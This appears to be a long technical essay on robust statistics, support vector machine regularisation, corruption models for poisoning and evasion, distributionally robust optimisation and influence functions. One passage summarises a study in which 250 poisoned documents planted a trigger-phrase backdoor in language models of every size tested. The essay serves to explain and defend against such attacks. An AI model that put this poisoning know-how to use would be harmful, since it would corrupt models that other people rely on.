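# Robust statistics and regularisation as defences against outliers and adversarial data in machine learning

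## Outliers, regularisation and the support vector machine

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong. Statisticians in this field measure how far an estimate moves when a few observations do not belong in the sample, and look for estimates that move little. In machine learning, regularisation adds a penalty on a model's size to its training error, so that training favours a small model over a large one that fits only slightly better.

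The support vector machine (SVM) is a regularised classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Training it means balancing errors on the data against the size of its weights. Kernel methods, the family it belongs to, were the state of the art only until the mid-2010s, according to *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019). But the SVM is still useful for studying what a penalty does when the data are bad, because its training problem nearly always has a single solution, which one can write down and analyse.

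### One wrong number

An outlier is a data point that does not come from the process the model should learn, whether it got into the data by accident or by design. The sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a mean of 3 and a median of 3. If a typist enters 500 instead of 5, the mean jumps to 102, far from all five numbers, but the median stays at 3. If the typist enters five million, the mean exceeds one million and the median is still 3.

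Real data can behave the same way, though less dramatically. In *Robust Estimation*, Frank Hampel (1973) reexamined ten measurements of how much longer patients slept on one drug than on another. Textbooks had copied these data for decades as an example of a normal distribution. Nine of the ten values lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30; without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24. The other robust estimates Hampel tried all fell between 1.24 and 1.40, well below the mean of all ten values.

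Wrong values are also common. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". These figures describe data from the 1960s and early 1970s, so they can't be assumed to hold for a data set scraped from the web, but they suggest that a perfectly clean sample is unlikely.

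A robust estimate describes the bulk of the data, and Hampel is clear that it helps only if the bulk is what one wants to know about. Incomes, for example, vary enormously, and the very large ones are real, so someone who wants the average income cannot discard them.

### How robust statistics began

John Tukey started the study of robust statistics with a survey in 1960. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard procedures react to deviations that look negligible. In Tukey's example, 90% of the observations come from a normal distribution and 10% from a normal distribution with three times the spread. Few of the resulting points look absurd, yet the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, so it needs about 1.4 times as many observations as the best estimate to reach the same accuracy.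 The median is already more efficient than the mean at this level of contamination. The standard deviation is even more sensitive. On purely normal data it is more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, another measure of spread, but Hampel reports that 0.18% contamination is enough to reverse the order.

A theory followed in 1964, when Peter Huber published what Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls the founding paper of the field. Huber kept the form of least squares and changed the function inside it. The mean of a sample is the number T that minimises the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − T)². An M-estimator is the number T that minimises

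Σ ρ(xᵢ − T)

for some chosen loss function ρ. The choice ρ(t) = t² gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median.

Robustness depends on the slope of ρ, because the slopes from all the points sum to zero at the minimum. Under the squared loss the slope grows with distance, so the value 500 pulls the estimate T to 102. Under the absolute loss every point contributes a slope of the same size, so only the number of points on each side of T matters. Huber's loss combines the two. It equals ½t² when |t| is below a threshold k, and k|t| − ½k² beyond it. With k = 1.5 and the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the slopes at T = 3 are, up to sign, −1.5, −1, 0, 1 and 1.5, which sum to zero. Changing the 5 to 500 leaves the last slope at 1.5, so the estimate remains 3.

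Huber derived this loss by looking for the estimate with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. In his model, each observation is good with probability 1 − η and may take any value with probability η, the contamination fraction. When the good data are normal and the contamination is symmetric, the best estimate is the one that minimises this loss, with k depending on η.

Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968 added two measures of robustness. The influence function measures how fast an estimate changes as a tiny share of the data is moved to a chosen point, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate useless. David Donoho and Huber popularised a simpler version of the breakdown point for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces this history. The early work dealt with accidental errors, such as slips of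 the pen, faulty instruments and misplaced decimal points, rather than sabotage. But Huber's model allowed the contaminated share of the data to take any values, so it needed little change to cover a deliberate opponent, and the lectures in *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) list adversarial contamination among the field's modern topics.

### The support vector machine

In a classification problem each training example consists of an input x, which is a list of numbers, and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes

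f(x) = w·x + b

and predicts the sign of the result. The weights w fix the direction of the boundary between the classes, and b shifts it.

If one such boundary separates the training examples without error, then infinitely many do, so one needs a rule for choosing among them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the boundary with the largest margin. The margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified points, with the inputs scaled to length at most one so that margins are comparable across data sets. A point x lies at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so one can fix the scale by requiring y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training point, with equality for the nearest ones. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖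 subject to this requirement. (Cortes and Vapnik measure the margin from one class to the other, so theirs is 2/‖w‖.)

Most real data sets are not separable. The natural fallback is the boundary with the fewest training errors, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. They therefore added up how far points fall short of the margin instead of counting the errors. The standard version now gives each point the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). A point on the correct side with y f(x) = 2 has a loss of 0. At 0.5 the loss is 0.5, because the point is correctly classified but too close to the boundary. A misclassified point at −3 has a loss of 4, and one at −100 has a loss of 101.

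Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, group the SVM with boosting and logistic regression, all of which replace the count of errors with a convex function that lies above it. Convexity makes the training problem tractable, but every convex loss except a constant one, including the hinge loss, is unbounded. An outlier can therefore add any amount to the total loss, whereas it adds at most one to a count of errors.

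On clean data, replacing the classification error with the hinge loss does little harm. Blanchard, Bousquet and Massart (2008), in *Statistical performance of support vector machines*, prove that the best possible classifier also has the smallest expected hinge loss. But that classifier is the best for the distribution that produced the data. If an attacker wrote a tenth of the examples, that distribution is a mixture of honest and planted examples, and the best classifier for the mixture may do poorly on the honest ones.

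Putting the two pieces together, an SVM minimises

λ‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over n training points. The regularisation strength λ sets the exchange rate between size and errors. When λ is close to zero, the training algorithm will accept large weights and a narrow margin to get one more example right. When λ is large, the weights stay small and the margin stays wide, at the cost of more examples that fall inside it or on the wrong side. Blanchard and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a choice among nested sets of models, each containing all classifiers up to some size R, with a charge of λR² for using the set.

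Many textbooks and software packages put the weight on the errors and minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)). Dividing by nC shows that the two forms agree when λ = 1/(2nC), so a large C means weak regularisation. (Blanchard and colleagues give the relation as 1/(nC), which drops the factor ½.) With 1,000 training points, C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.0005 and C = 0.01 to λ = 0.05. With 100,000 points, C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.000005. Keeping C fixed while the data set grows therefore weakens the regularisation.

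C also has a second meaning, which is easier to see from the solution. The optimal weights are a weighted sum of training points,

w = Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

with every coefficient aᵢ between 0 and C. Points that are correct with room to spare get a coefficient of zero. The remaining ones are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. In Cortes and Vapnik's experiments on handwritten postal digits, a linear classifier had on average 200 support vectors out of 7,300 training images. So the SVM disregards most of its data, but the points it disregards are the easy ones. A mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary always gets the full coefficient C. That resembles the median more than the mean, since the coefficient stops growing however far away the point lies. What the ceiling on aᵢ does not limit is the length of xᵢ itself.

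A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of x and x′ after a map Φ has taken both into another space, usually one with many more dimensions; *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) gives the formal definition. Because the SVM uses only inner products, replacing each of them with k can produce a curved boundary without computing Φ. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ leaves the inputs unchanged, so a point a thousand times further out has a thousand times the length. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²) with width s, gives k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so every input has length one after the map, including the 500s. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) therefore calls the Gaussian kernel bounded and the polynomial kernels, of which the linear one is the simplest,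 unbounded. Scaling all inputs to length at most one also removes the problem for the linear kernel, provided that the bad points are scaled too and do not determine the scale.

### Why the penalty is there

The people who put the penalty into the SVM were worried about overfitting, not bad data. Overfitting happens when a model reproduces the accidents of its training sample and then does badly on new examples. Kernels increase this risk. In Cortes and Vapnik's postal experiments, polynomials of degree 7 gave a space of about 10¹⁶ dimensions, against 7,300 training images, so a method that only reduced training error could have fitted almost any labelling. The SVM's error on new digits was 4.7% at degree 2 and 4.3% at degree 7, so the extra dimensions did not increase its error.

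Cortes and Vapnik explain this with a bound. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the set of classifiers being considered. Limiting ‖w‖ can keep that set small even when there are very many dimensions, and they write that minimising the weights "prevents an over-fitting problem". Christmann and Steinwart use λ for the same purpose. Blanchard and colleagues found that a penalty proportional to ‖w‖ is enough for their guarantee, which suggests that the customary ‖w‖² penalty is heavier than this purpose requires.

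All of these arguments assume that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Planted or corrupted examples break that assumption, so the guarantees do not hold for data that contains them.

There are still reasons to hope that the penalty helps. Setting w and b to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 on every training point and no penalty, so the minimum of the objective is at most 1 and ‖w‖ is at most 1/√λ. With λ = 0.01, ‖w‖ cannot exceed 10 for any training data, including data written by an adversary. *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019) notes that under a squared loss, a positive λ also makes the equations for the solution better conditioned, so small changes in the data cause smaller changes in the answer. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves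 that training a regularised SVM is equivalent to training an unregularised one against the worst disturbance of the inputs within a certain limit. It concludes that robustness is the reason regularised SVMs generalise well.

But Xu and colleagues distinguish this kind of robustness, which concerns disturbances of a known and limited size, from the kind that Huber and Hampel studied, where a few points may take any values. The bound on ‖w‖ also limits only the length of the weight vector, so a vector within the bound can still point in exactly the wrong direction. These limitations raise the question of whether a penalty designed against overfitting also protects against bad data, and if so, against which bad data and how much of it.

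## Deciding which corruption to guard against

A method can withstand one kind of bad data and fail completely on another, so the first step is to specify the threat. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For someone training a classifier, this means choosing what to assume about when the corruption happens, what it can change and what limits it.

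### When, what and how much

A spammer can attack a spam filter before training by getting misleading messages into the mail it learns from. Or the spammer can wait until the filter is running and reword messages until they get through. Security researchers call the first attack poisoning and the second evasion. Accidents can also happen at either stage. Someone may mislabel some of the training mail, or people may start writing about new things after the filter goes live.

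What an attacker can change depends on how the data are collected. For example, if a spam filter learns from a "report spam" button, senders supply the inputs and recipients supply the labels. A spammer who only sends mail controls some of the inputs, but one who also runs a few hundred mail accounts controls the labels on the mail those accounts receive.

The corruption must also be limited, since no method works against an attacker who can change all the data arbitrarily. Usually, either a fraction η of the points can be changed arbitrarily, or every point can be changed slightly. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 1,000 measurements changes all of them but moves their mean by only 0.01, while replacing ten of them changes 1% of the data and can move the mean by any amount.

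Corruption is sometimes better measured as a number of samples than as a fraction of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A defence that tolerates a tiny fixed percentage could therefore look adequate on one data set and let the same attack through on a larger or smaller one.

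But this attack is a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the trigger appears. An attacker who wants to raise a classifier's overall error has to overcome the influence of the clean data, so the fraction of corrupted data matters. Whether to specify the amount of corruption as a percentage or a count therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

### Five models of corruption

Most published guarantees assume one of five models of corruption. In the examples, a spam filter learns from n = 10,000 labelled messages, and the corruption level η is 3%, or 300 messages.

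- Huber contamination: this is Huber's model from the previous section, in which each example is bad with probability η. The attacker may choose any distribution for the bad examples, but must choose it before the data exist. Example: a spammer writes a batch of misleading messages in advance, and they end up as about 3% of the training mail.
- Strong contamination: the attacker sees all n examples and replaces up to ηn of them with anything. Example: an insider reads the archive, deletes the 300 most telling spam messages and puts forgeries in their place.
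- Malicious noise: chance selects each example with probability η, and the attacker may replace both the input and the label of the selected ones. Example: about 3% of the messages happen to pass through a hacked server, where the spammer can rewrite the text and the label.
- Adversarial label noise: the attacker picks up to ηn examples and changes their labels, but cannot touch the inputs. Example: accounts that belong to the spammer mark 300 spam messages as legitimate.
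- Norm-bounded perturbation: the attacker may replace every input x by x + δ, where the length of δ is at most some ε. Example: once the filter is running, the spammer swaps a few words in every message.

The names vary between fields. Learning theorists call strong contamination "nasty noise" and often treat adversarial label noise under agnostic learning.

Strong contamination includes adversarial label noise as a special case and is at least as hard to handle as malicious noise. The gaps between the models are sometimes small. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker who can only add points gains very little by seeing the sample first, provided that the learner collects a larger sample than it needs and trains on a random part of it. The attacker cannot know which points the learner will keep. With this subsampling,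 Huber contamination and malicious noise are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in data and computation.

Strong contamination also lets the attacker choose which clean points to remove. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harder this extra power makes learning. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee, even with unlimited computing time, is η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for strong contamination. At η = 10%, these errors are about 11% and 20%.

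For fast algorithms, how malicious noise compares with strong contamination depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of inputs. If an algorithm must work for every distribution, one that tolerates malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates strong contamination at the same rate, with some extra error. If it must work only for one known distribution, the tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which much of cryptography relies on). The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels.

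The SVM is not in that last group. The hinge losses of a contradictory pair add up to 2 while f(x) lies between −1 and 1, but to 1 + |f(x)| outside that range, so a pair far from the boundary still influences it. A proof that some SVM tolerates malicious noise therefore does not automatically cover the insider who chooses what to delete.

Not all of an estimate's movement after a change in the data is damage. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) includes a harmless "adversary" who replaces a random fraction η of the points with fresh clean ones. The paper shows that, for n points of normal data in d dimensions, any estimate of the mean with the best possible accuracy must still move by an amount of order √(ηd/n). An attacker who chooses the points and their new values forces a further movement of order η. With d = 100, n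 = 10,000 and η = 1%, both terms equal 0.01, ignoring constants. Anyone measuring the effect of poisoning in high dimensions should compare it with the effect of replacing the same fraction of points at random with clean ones.

### Damage before and after the decision

Of the three choices, timing affects the method most, because it can reverse how one should treat a badly fitted point. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game between a statistician, who chooses a model θ, and nature, which chooses the corruption.

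Suppose first that the training data are clean but the world may change after the model goes into use. The statistician moves first, and nature can pick whatever change hurts that particular model most. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for this by solving

min over θ of max over Q in B of the expected loss of θ under Q,

where B is a set of distributions close to the training data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Confusingly, the term "distributional robustness" comes from Huber, who used it for methods that deal with outliers.

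In robust statistics nature has already moved. The training data contain the damage, the model will face clean data, and the sample still holds information about what those look like. So the statistician can afford some optimism and look for the most favourable correction:

min over θ of min over Q in R of the expected loss of θ under Q,

where R is a set of distributions that the data might have had before the corruption. Only one word differs between the two problems, but it changes which points count.

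### The same five numbers under both methods

For the mistyped sample from the previous section (1, 2, 3, 4, 500), the task is to choose one number θ with a small average squared distance to the data. Both methods may reweight the five points, as long as the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/4, so each method can give one point zero weight.

DRO gives the weight to the points that fit worst, so it drops the 4, which lies nearest to its estimate, and returns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 500, which is 126.5. The optimistic method drops the 500 and returns 2.5. The last two columns of the table give the average squared error of each estimate in two scenarios. In the first, the 500 was a typing error and new data look like 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the second, large values are real and become more common, so new data look like 1, 2, 3, 500.

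| Method | Weight on the 500 | Estimate | Error if the 500 was a mistake | Error if large values become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.20 | 102 | 9,803 | 47,102 |
| DRO (worst case) | 0.25 | 126.5 | 15,254 | 46,501 |
| Robust statistics (best case) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 61,877 |

Each defence is the best of the three options in the scenario it was designed for and the worst in the other. For example, if the 500 was a mistake, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does more harm than using no protection.

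The same thing happens with a classifier. Blanchet and colleagues show that when the budget for reweighting is small, the worst-case weights rise in proportion to how far a point's loss exceeds the average loss. If four training examples have hinge losses of 0, 0.5, 4 and 101, equal weighting gives each a weight of 0.25. A modest worst-case reweighting, in which every unit of loss above the average adds 1% to a point's weight, changes the weights to 0.18, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.44. If the last example is a spam message that the spammer has labelled as legitimate, DRO has almost doubled the spammer's influence.

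High-loss points may be legitimate messages from a small group of users, such as the 2% who write in a language that the filter handles badly. DRO raises the weight of these messages, and Blanchet and colleagues mention protecting minority groups as one of its uses. A method that discards the worst-fitted 2% could remove exactly these users from the training data while barely changing its average accuracy.

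### How firm the contrast is

In a sense, DRO does give a valid guarantee on poisoned data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, use the fact that distance is symmetric. If the training distribution lies within ε of the clean one, then the clean one lies within ε of the training distribution, so a worst case over that range covers it. In the example, equal weights on 1, 2, 3 and 4 are among the permitted reweightings, and DRO guarantees an error of at most 46,501 on them. Its estimate of 126.5 meets that guarantee, with an actual error of 15,377, but is useless for numbers between 1 and 4.

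In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) think the conflict arises because DRO normally assumes nothing about the clean data, not because it is pessimistic. Without such assumptions, DRO cannot distinguish a planted outlier from a rare but genuine value. If the loss is unbounded and the set B allows even a tiny share of the data to take any value, the worst case is infinite for every model. (The example avoids this only because reweighting cannot create new values.) Assuming that the clean data follow, for instance, a normal distribution with an unknown mean removes many of the absurd distributions from B. For a class of such families, Chan and colleagues prove that the resulting range for the unknown parameter is never wider than one built on Huber's classical estimator.

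They also object to the min-min problem, which they call "antithetical to a robust formulation", because its supporters justify it mainly by pointing out that it reproduces known robust estimators. The objection is fair for the general method, because with a large enough set R, the best case is a distribution that fits the model perfectly, whatever the data. But Blanchet, Li, Lin and Zhang cite one direct guarantee. If the clean data have light tails, and R contains only distributions whose mean barely moves when a small share of their probability mass is removed, the min-min estimate of the mean achieves the best possible dependence on η, the dimension and the sample size.

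Both sides need an assumption about the clean data, and any description of the threat should include one. For the spam filter, this assumption might be that legitimate messages rarely exceed a certain length, or that no single sender accounts for more than 1% of the mail.

A method that corrects the data also has to penalise changes in a way that suits the expected corruption. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds an optimistic method that moves suspicious points instead of ignoring them, with a penalty based on the distance moved. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, moving one point by 100 units adds 10, while moving 100 points by one unit each adds 100, so the method tends to bring a few outliers a long way back. If the penalty is the squared distance, the single long move adds 10,000 and the 100 short ones still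 add 100, so the method shifts everything a little. In a simulated regression, the square-root penalty recovered the right line and the squared penalty did not, because the corruption consisted of a few gross outliers.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can also use distances, but in the opposite way, by moving the points to where they increase the loss most. Xu and colleagues proved that the SVM penalty is equivalent to protecting against a worst case of this kind. By the argument from timing, the penalty should therefore help most against small changes to inputs and least against planted examples.

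The table below lists a measure of the damage and a remedy to try first for each threat. Backdoors and changes in the mix of cases, which none of the five models describes well, have their own rows.

| Threat | When it strikes | What to measure | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination, including accidental outliers | Before training | Influence function for a tiny share of bad data, breakdown point for a large one | Bounded loss, with inputs of limited length |
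| Strong contamination | Before training | Breakdown point, and error on clean data as η grows | Down-weighting or removing suspicious points |
| Malicious noise | Before training | Largest η at which the error stays acceptable, given the margin γ | Large margin combined with down-weighting |
| Adversarial label noise | Before training | Error on clean data after the most harmful label changes | Bounded loss |
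| Backdoor | Before training | Success rate of the trigger for a given number of planted examples | Control over data sources |
| Norm-bounded perturbation | Usually after training | Worst-case error when each input moves by at most ε | Penalty on ‖w‖ for a linear model, training on perturbed inputs for a neural network |
| Changed mix of cases | After training | Worst-case error over plausible reweightings or subgroups | DRO |

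## Measuring the effect of one bad point with influence functions

Hampel's influence function describes what a very small amount of bad data does to an estimate. Call the distribution of the clean data P and the estimate computed from it T(P). Replace a share η of the data with copies of a single value z, divide the resulting change in the estimate by η, and let η shrink to zero:

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − η)P + ηΔz) − T(P)] / η as η → 0,

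where Δz is the distribution that puts all its weight on z. If IF(500) = 497, for example, putting 0.1% of the data at 500 moves the estimate by about 0.5.

The most important property of IF(z) is whether it keeps growing as z becomes more extreme. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) gives the standard reason, which is that any mixture of bad values making up a share η of the data causes an error of, to a first approximation, η times their average influence. If the influence function is bounded, a small share of bad data can therefore do only limited damage, wherever an attacker puts it.

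### The mean, with and without a penalty

Contaminating a distribution with mean μ gives a new mean of (1 − η)μ + ηz. The change is η(z − μ), so

IF(z) = z − μ.

This function is a straight line, so the influence of a single point is unbounded. For the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the influence of 500 is 497. Tukey's sensitivity curve, which can be used to check this on the sample itself, adds one point and multiplies the resulting change in the estimate by the new sample size. Adding 500 as a sixth value raises the mean from 3 to 85.83, and six times the difference is 497.

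Now add a penalty. The penalised mean minimises the average of (x − T)² plus λT², and setting the derivative to zero gives T = μ/(1 + λ). Contamination replaces μ with (1 − η)μ + ηz, so

IF(z) = (z − μ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the line is half as steep but still unbounded, so an attacker can cancel the protection by moving the bad value twice as far from μ.

The penalty halves the effect of the bad value, but it also halves the estimate on clean data, from 3 to 1.5, so the damage relative to the estimate is unchanged. This is a serious limitation for a classifier, because only the sign of the score decides the label, and halving every score changes no signs.

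### A loss with a limited slope

Huber's loss gives a different result, because its slope ψ(t) stops growing once |t| exceeds k. Suppose T minimises the average Huber loss plus ½λT². (The ½ matches the one in Huber's loss, so λ has the same meaning as for the penalised mean.) At the minimum, the average of ψ(x − T) equals λT. After contamination, this condition becomes

(1 − η) · average of ψ(x − T) + η ψ(z − T) = λT.

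Differentiating with respect to η at η = 0, and solving for the rate at which T moves, gives

IF(z) = [ψ(z − T) − λT] / (p + λ),

where p is the share of clean points within k of T. The bad value appears only inside ψ, which never exceeds k. With k = 1.5 and no penalty, three of the five sample points lie within 1.5 of the estimate, so p = 0.6 and the influence is at most 1.5/0.6 = 2.5.

| Loss | λ | Estimate on clean data | Influence of 500 | Influence of 5,000,000 |
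|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 3 | 497 | 4,999,997 |
| Squared | 1 | 1.5 | 248.5 | 2,499,998.5 |
| Huber | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Huber | 1 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The penalty changes the numbers in both halves of the table, but only changing the loss bounds the influence. In the formula, λ appears in the denominator and shifts the numerator by a constant. Neither effect limits ψ(z − T), whose growth depends on the loss.

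The same holds for more elaborate estimators. *On regularization methods based on Rényi's pseudodistances for sparse high-dimensional linear regression* (2020) studies a family of robust regression methods with several penalties and finds that the choice of penalty does not affect whether the influence is bounded. In Bayesian statistics, the prior acts as the penalty because it favours some parameter values before any data are seen. Marusic and colleagues prove that bounded influence still requires a bounded slope in this setting.

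### Extreme inputs

So far each data point has been a single number. In regression and classification a point also has an input x, and a bad input can do damage of its own. Take a linear model that predicts y by w·x. The pull of a point on w is the slope of the loss at its error, multiplied by x:

ψ(y − w·x) x.

Huber's loss caps the first factor but not the length of x. Statisticians call a point with an extreme input a leverage point.

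Ridge regression combines the squared loss with a penalty on the squared weights, so it is the closest relative of the SVM among the classical methods. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, derive its influence function. With the penalty written as 2λ‖w‖², it is

IF(x, y) = (E[xxᵀ] + 2λI)⁻¹ [(y − w·x)x − c],

where E is the average over the clean data, I is the identity matrix and c is the average of (y − w·x)x over the clean data. Again λ sits inside the inverse and scales the result. The influence is unbounded in y. It is also unbounded in x, where it grows with the square of the length, because x appears in the error as well. Huber's loss reduces the growth in x from quadratic to linear but does not stop it.

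Öllerer and colleagues also plotted the influence functions for a model with one input and a true slope of 1.5. With the squared loss, the surface looked the same with no penalty as it did with the ridge penalty or either of two others at λ = 0.1. Changing the loss produced clearly different surfaces. The penalty's effect is usually minor, but they warn that it can be substantial for particular combinations of λ and slope.

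### Kernel methods

Christmann and Steinwart extended this analysis to kernel methods. Let f minimise λ‖f‖² plus the average loss L(y, f(x)), and let L′ and L″ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. If L is convex and smooth and the kernel is continuous and bounded, the influence of a bad example z = (x, y) is

IF(z) = S⁻¹ E[L′(Y, f(X)) Φ(X)] − L′(y, f(x)) S⁻¹ Φ(x),

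with

S = 2λ · id + E[L″(Y, f(X)) ⟨Φ(X), ·⟩ Φ(X)].

Φ is the kernel's feature map, E averages over the clean examples (X, Y), and id is the identity operator on functions. S measures how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The formula uses the inverse of S because a given pull moves the solution further when the objective is flatter.

The first term accounts for the weight that the clean data lose, and it is the same for every z. The second depends on the bad example through two factors, the slope of the loss and the mapped input. Christmann and Steinwart point out that classical robust regression has the same structure, with one factor measuring how unusual the label is and the other how unusual the input is.

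A convex loss has L″ ≥ 0, so the curvature is at least 2λ in every direction and S⁻¹ multiplies lengths by at most 1/(2λ). If the slope of the loss is at most 1 and every mapped input has length at most 1, each of the two terms in the influence function has length at most 1/(2λ). The influence is then at most 1/λ, a bound that rises from 10 at λ = 0.1 to 1,000 at λ = 0.001.

In regression with a Gaussian kernel and labels that can be any number, the influence of one bad point is bounded if and only if the slope of the loss is bounded. The logistic loss has a bounded slope, but the squared loss does not. In classification the slope of the squared loss is bounded too, because the label can only be +1 or −1. The slope is 2|y − f(x)|, and with a Gaussian kernel |f(x)| is at most 1/√λ, so the slope is at most 2(1 + 1/√λ). At λ = 0.01 this bound is 22, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. *On Robustness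 Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions for bounded influence in classification that cover kernel logistic regression and SVMs.

Christmann and Steinwart (2007) illustrated both factors with 101 simulated points, whose inputs run from −5 to 5 and whose labels equal the input plus noise. They first moved one point to x = −2, y = 100. With a Gaussian kernel, this point distorted the fitted curve much more under the squared loss than under the ε-insensitive loss. The ε-insensitive loss, standard in SVM regression, ignores errors smaller than ε and grows linearly beyond that. They then kept the ε-insensitive loss and added up to three copies of the point x = 100, y = 0. These leverage points had a large effect with a linear kernel, but the predictions with a Gaussian kernel stayed stable.

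That stability is limited, because a single example can largely determine a flexible kernel model's predictions where there is little or no other training data. A strange, mislabelled message may therefore have little effect on a spam filter with a Gaussian kernel overall, but still teach it the wrong label for very similar messages.

The objective also has a weakness that the influence function doesn't reveal. It averages the losses, and an average is not a robust estimate. In regression, contamination with sufficiently heavy tails makes the average loss infinite for any η above zero. This cannot happen to an SVM classifier with labels of ±1 and a bounded kernel.

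### Kinks in the loss and in the penalty

The formula for kernel methods requires the second derivative of the loss, but the hinge loss has none at y f(x) = 1, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. This matters in practice because support vectors whose coefficients lie strictly between 0 and C sit exactly at this kink, and a trained SVM normally has some.

Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, deal with kinks by using a derivative that may differ between directions. At the kink of the hinge loss, lowering y f(x) by a small amount h raises the loss by h, while increasing it leaves the loss at zero. No single slope describes both, but a Bouligand derivative can record one for each direction. The Bouligand influence function for a contaminating distribution Q is the quantity B that satisfies

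T((1 − η)P + ηQ) = T(P) + ηB + an error that shrinks faster than η.

Where it exists, it equals Hampel's influence function. Doubling a small η doubles the effect, up to that error.

The resulting formula looks like the earlier one, again with 2λ times the identity inside the inverse. Christmann and Van Messem show that the influence is bounded for a bounded kernel and a convex loss of bounded slope, provided that λ is large enough compared with the second derivative of the loss. For a piecewise linear loss, the second derivative counts as zero, so any positive λ is large enough. They work out the result for three regression losses: the ε-insensitive loss, Huber's loss and the pinball loss, which estimates quantiles. They do not work it out for the hinge loss, which is also piecewise linear.

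Applying the result to an SVM classifier takes some care, because the theorem needs assumptions about the data near the kinks in the loss. For the ε-insensitive and pinball losses, the probability of a label in an interval of length a must be at most c·a^(1+ξ), for some positive ξ, throughout a range around the prediction. Taken literally, this assumption allows no data in that range, because dividing the range into n equal pieces gives a bound on its total probability that tends to zero as n grows.

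When the fit moves a little, some examples cross the kink and their slopes change. This adds curvature that the formula omits because it takes the second derivative to be zero. More curvature means less influence, so the formula overestimates influence, which is the safer error. Still, the theorem does not cover a training set with several examples exactly on the kink. The logistic loss avoids the problem, and Christmann and Van Messem note that their result for it holds for any finite data set.

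A penalty can also have a kink. The lasso combines the squared loss with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Öllerer and colleagues derive its influence function directly, then confirm the result by replacing |w| with the smooth function w·tanh(Kw) and letting K grow. According to *Asymptotic linear expansion of regularized M-estimators* (2019), Avella-Medina later generalised this smoothing argument to other losses and penalties.

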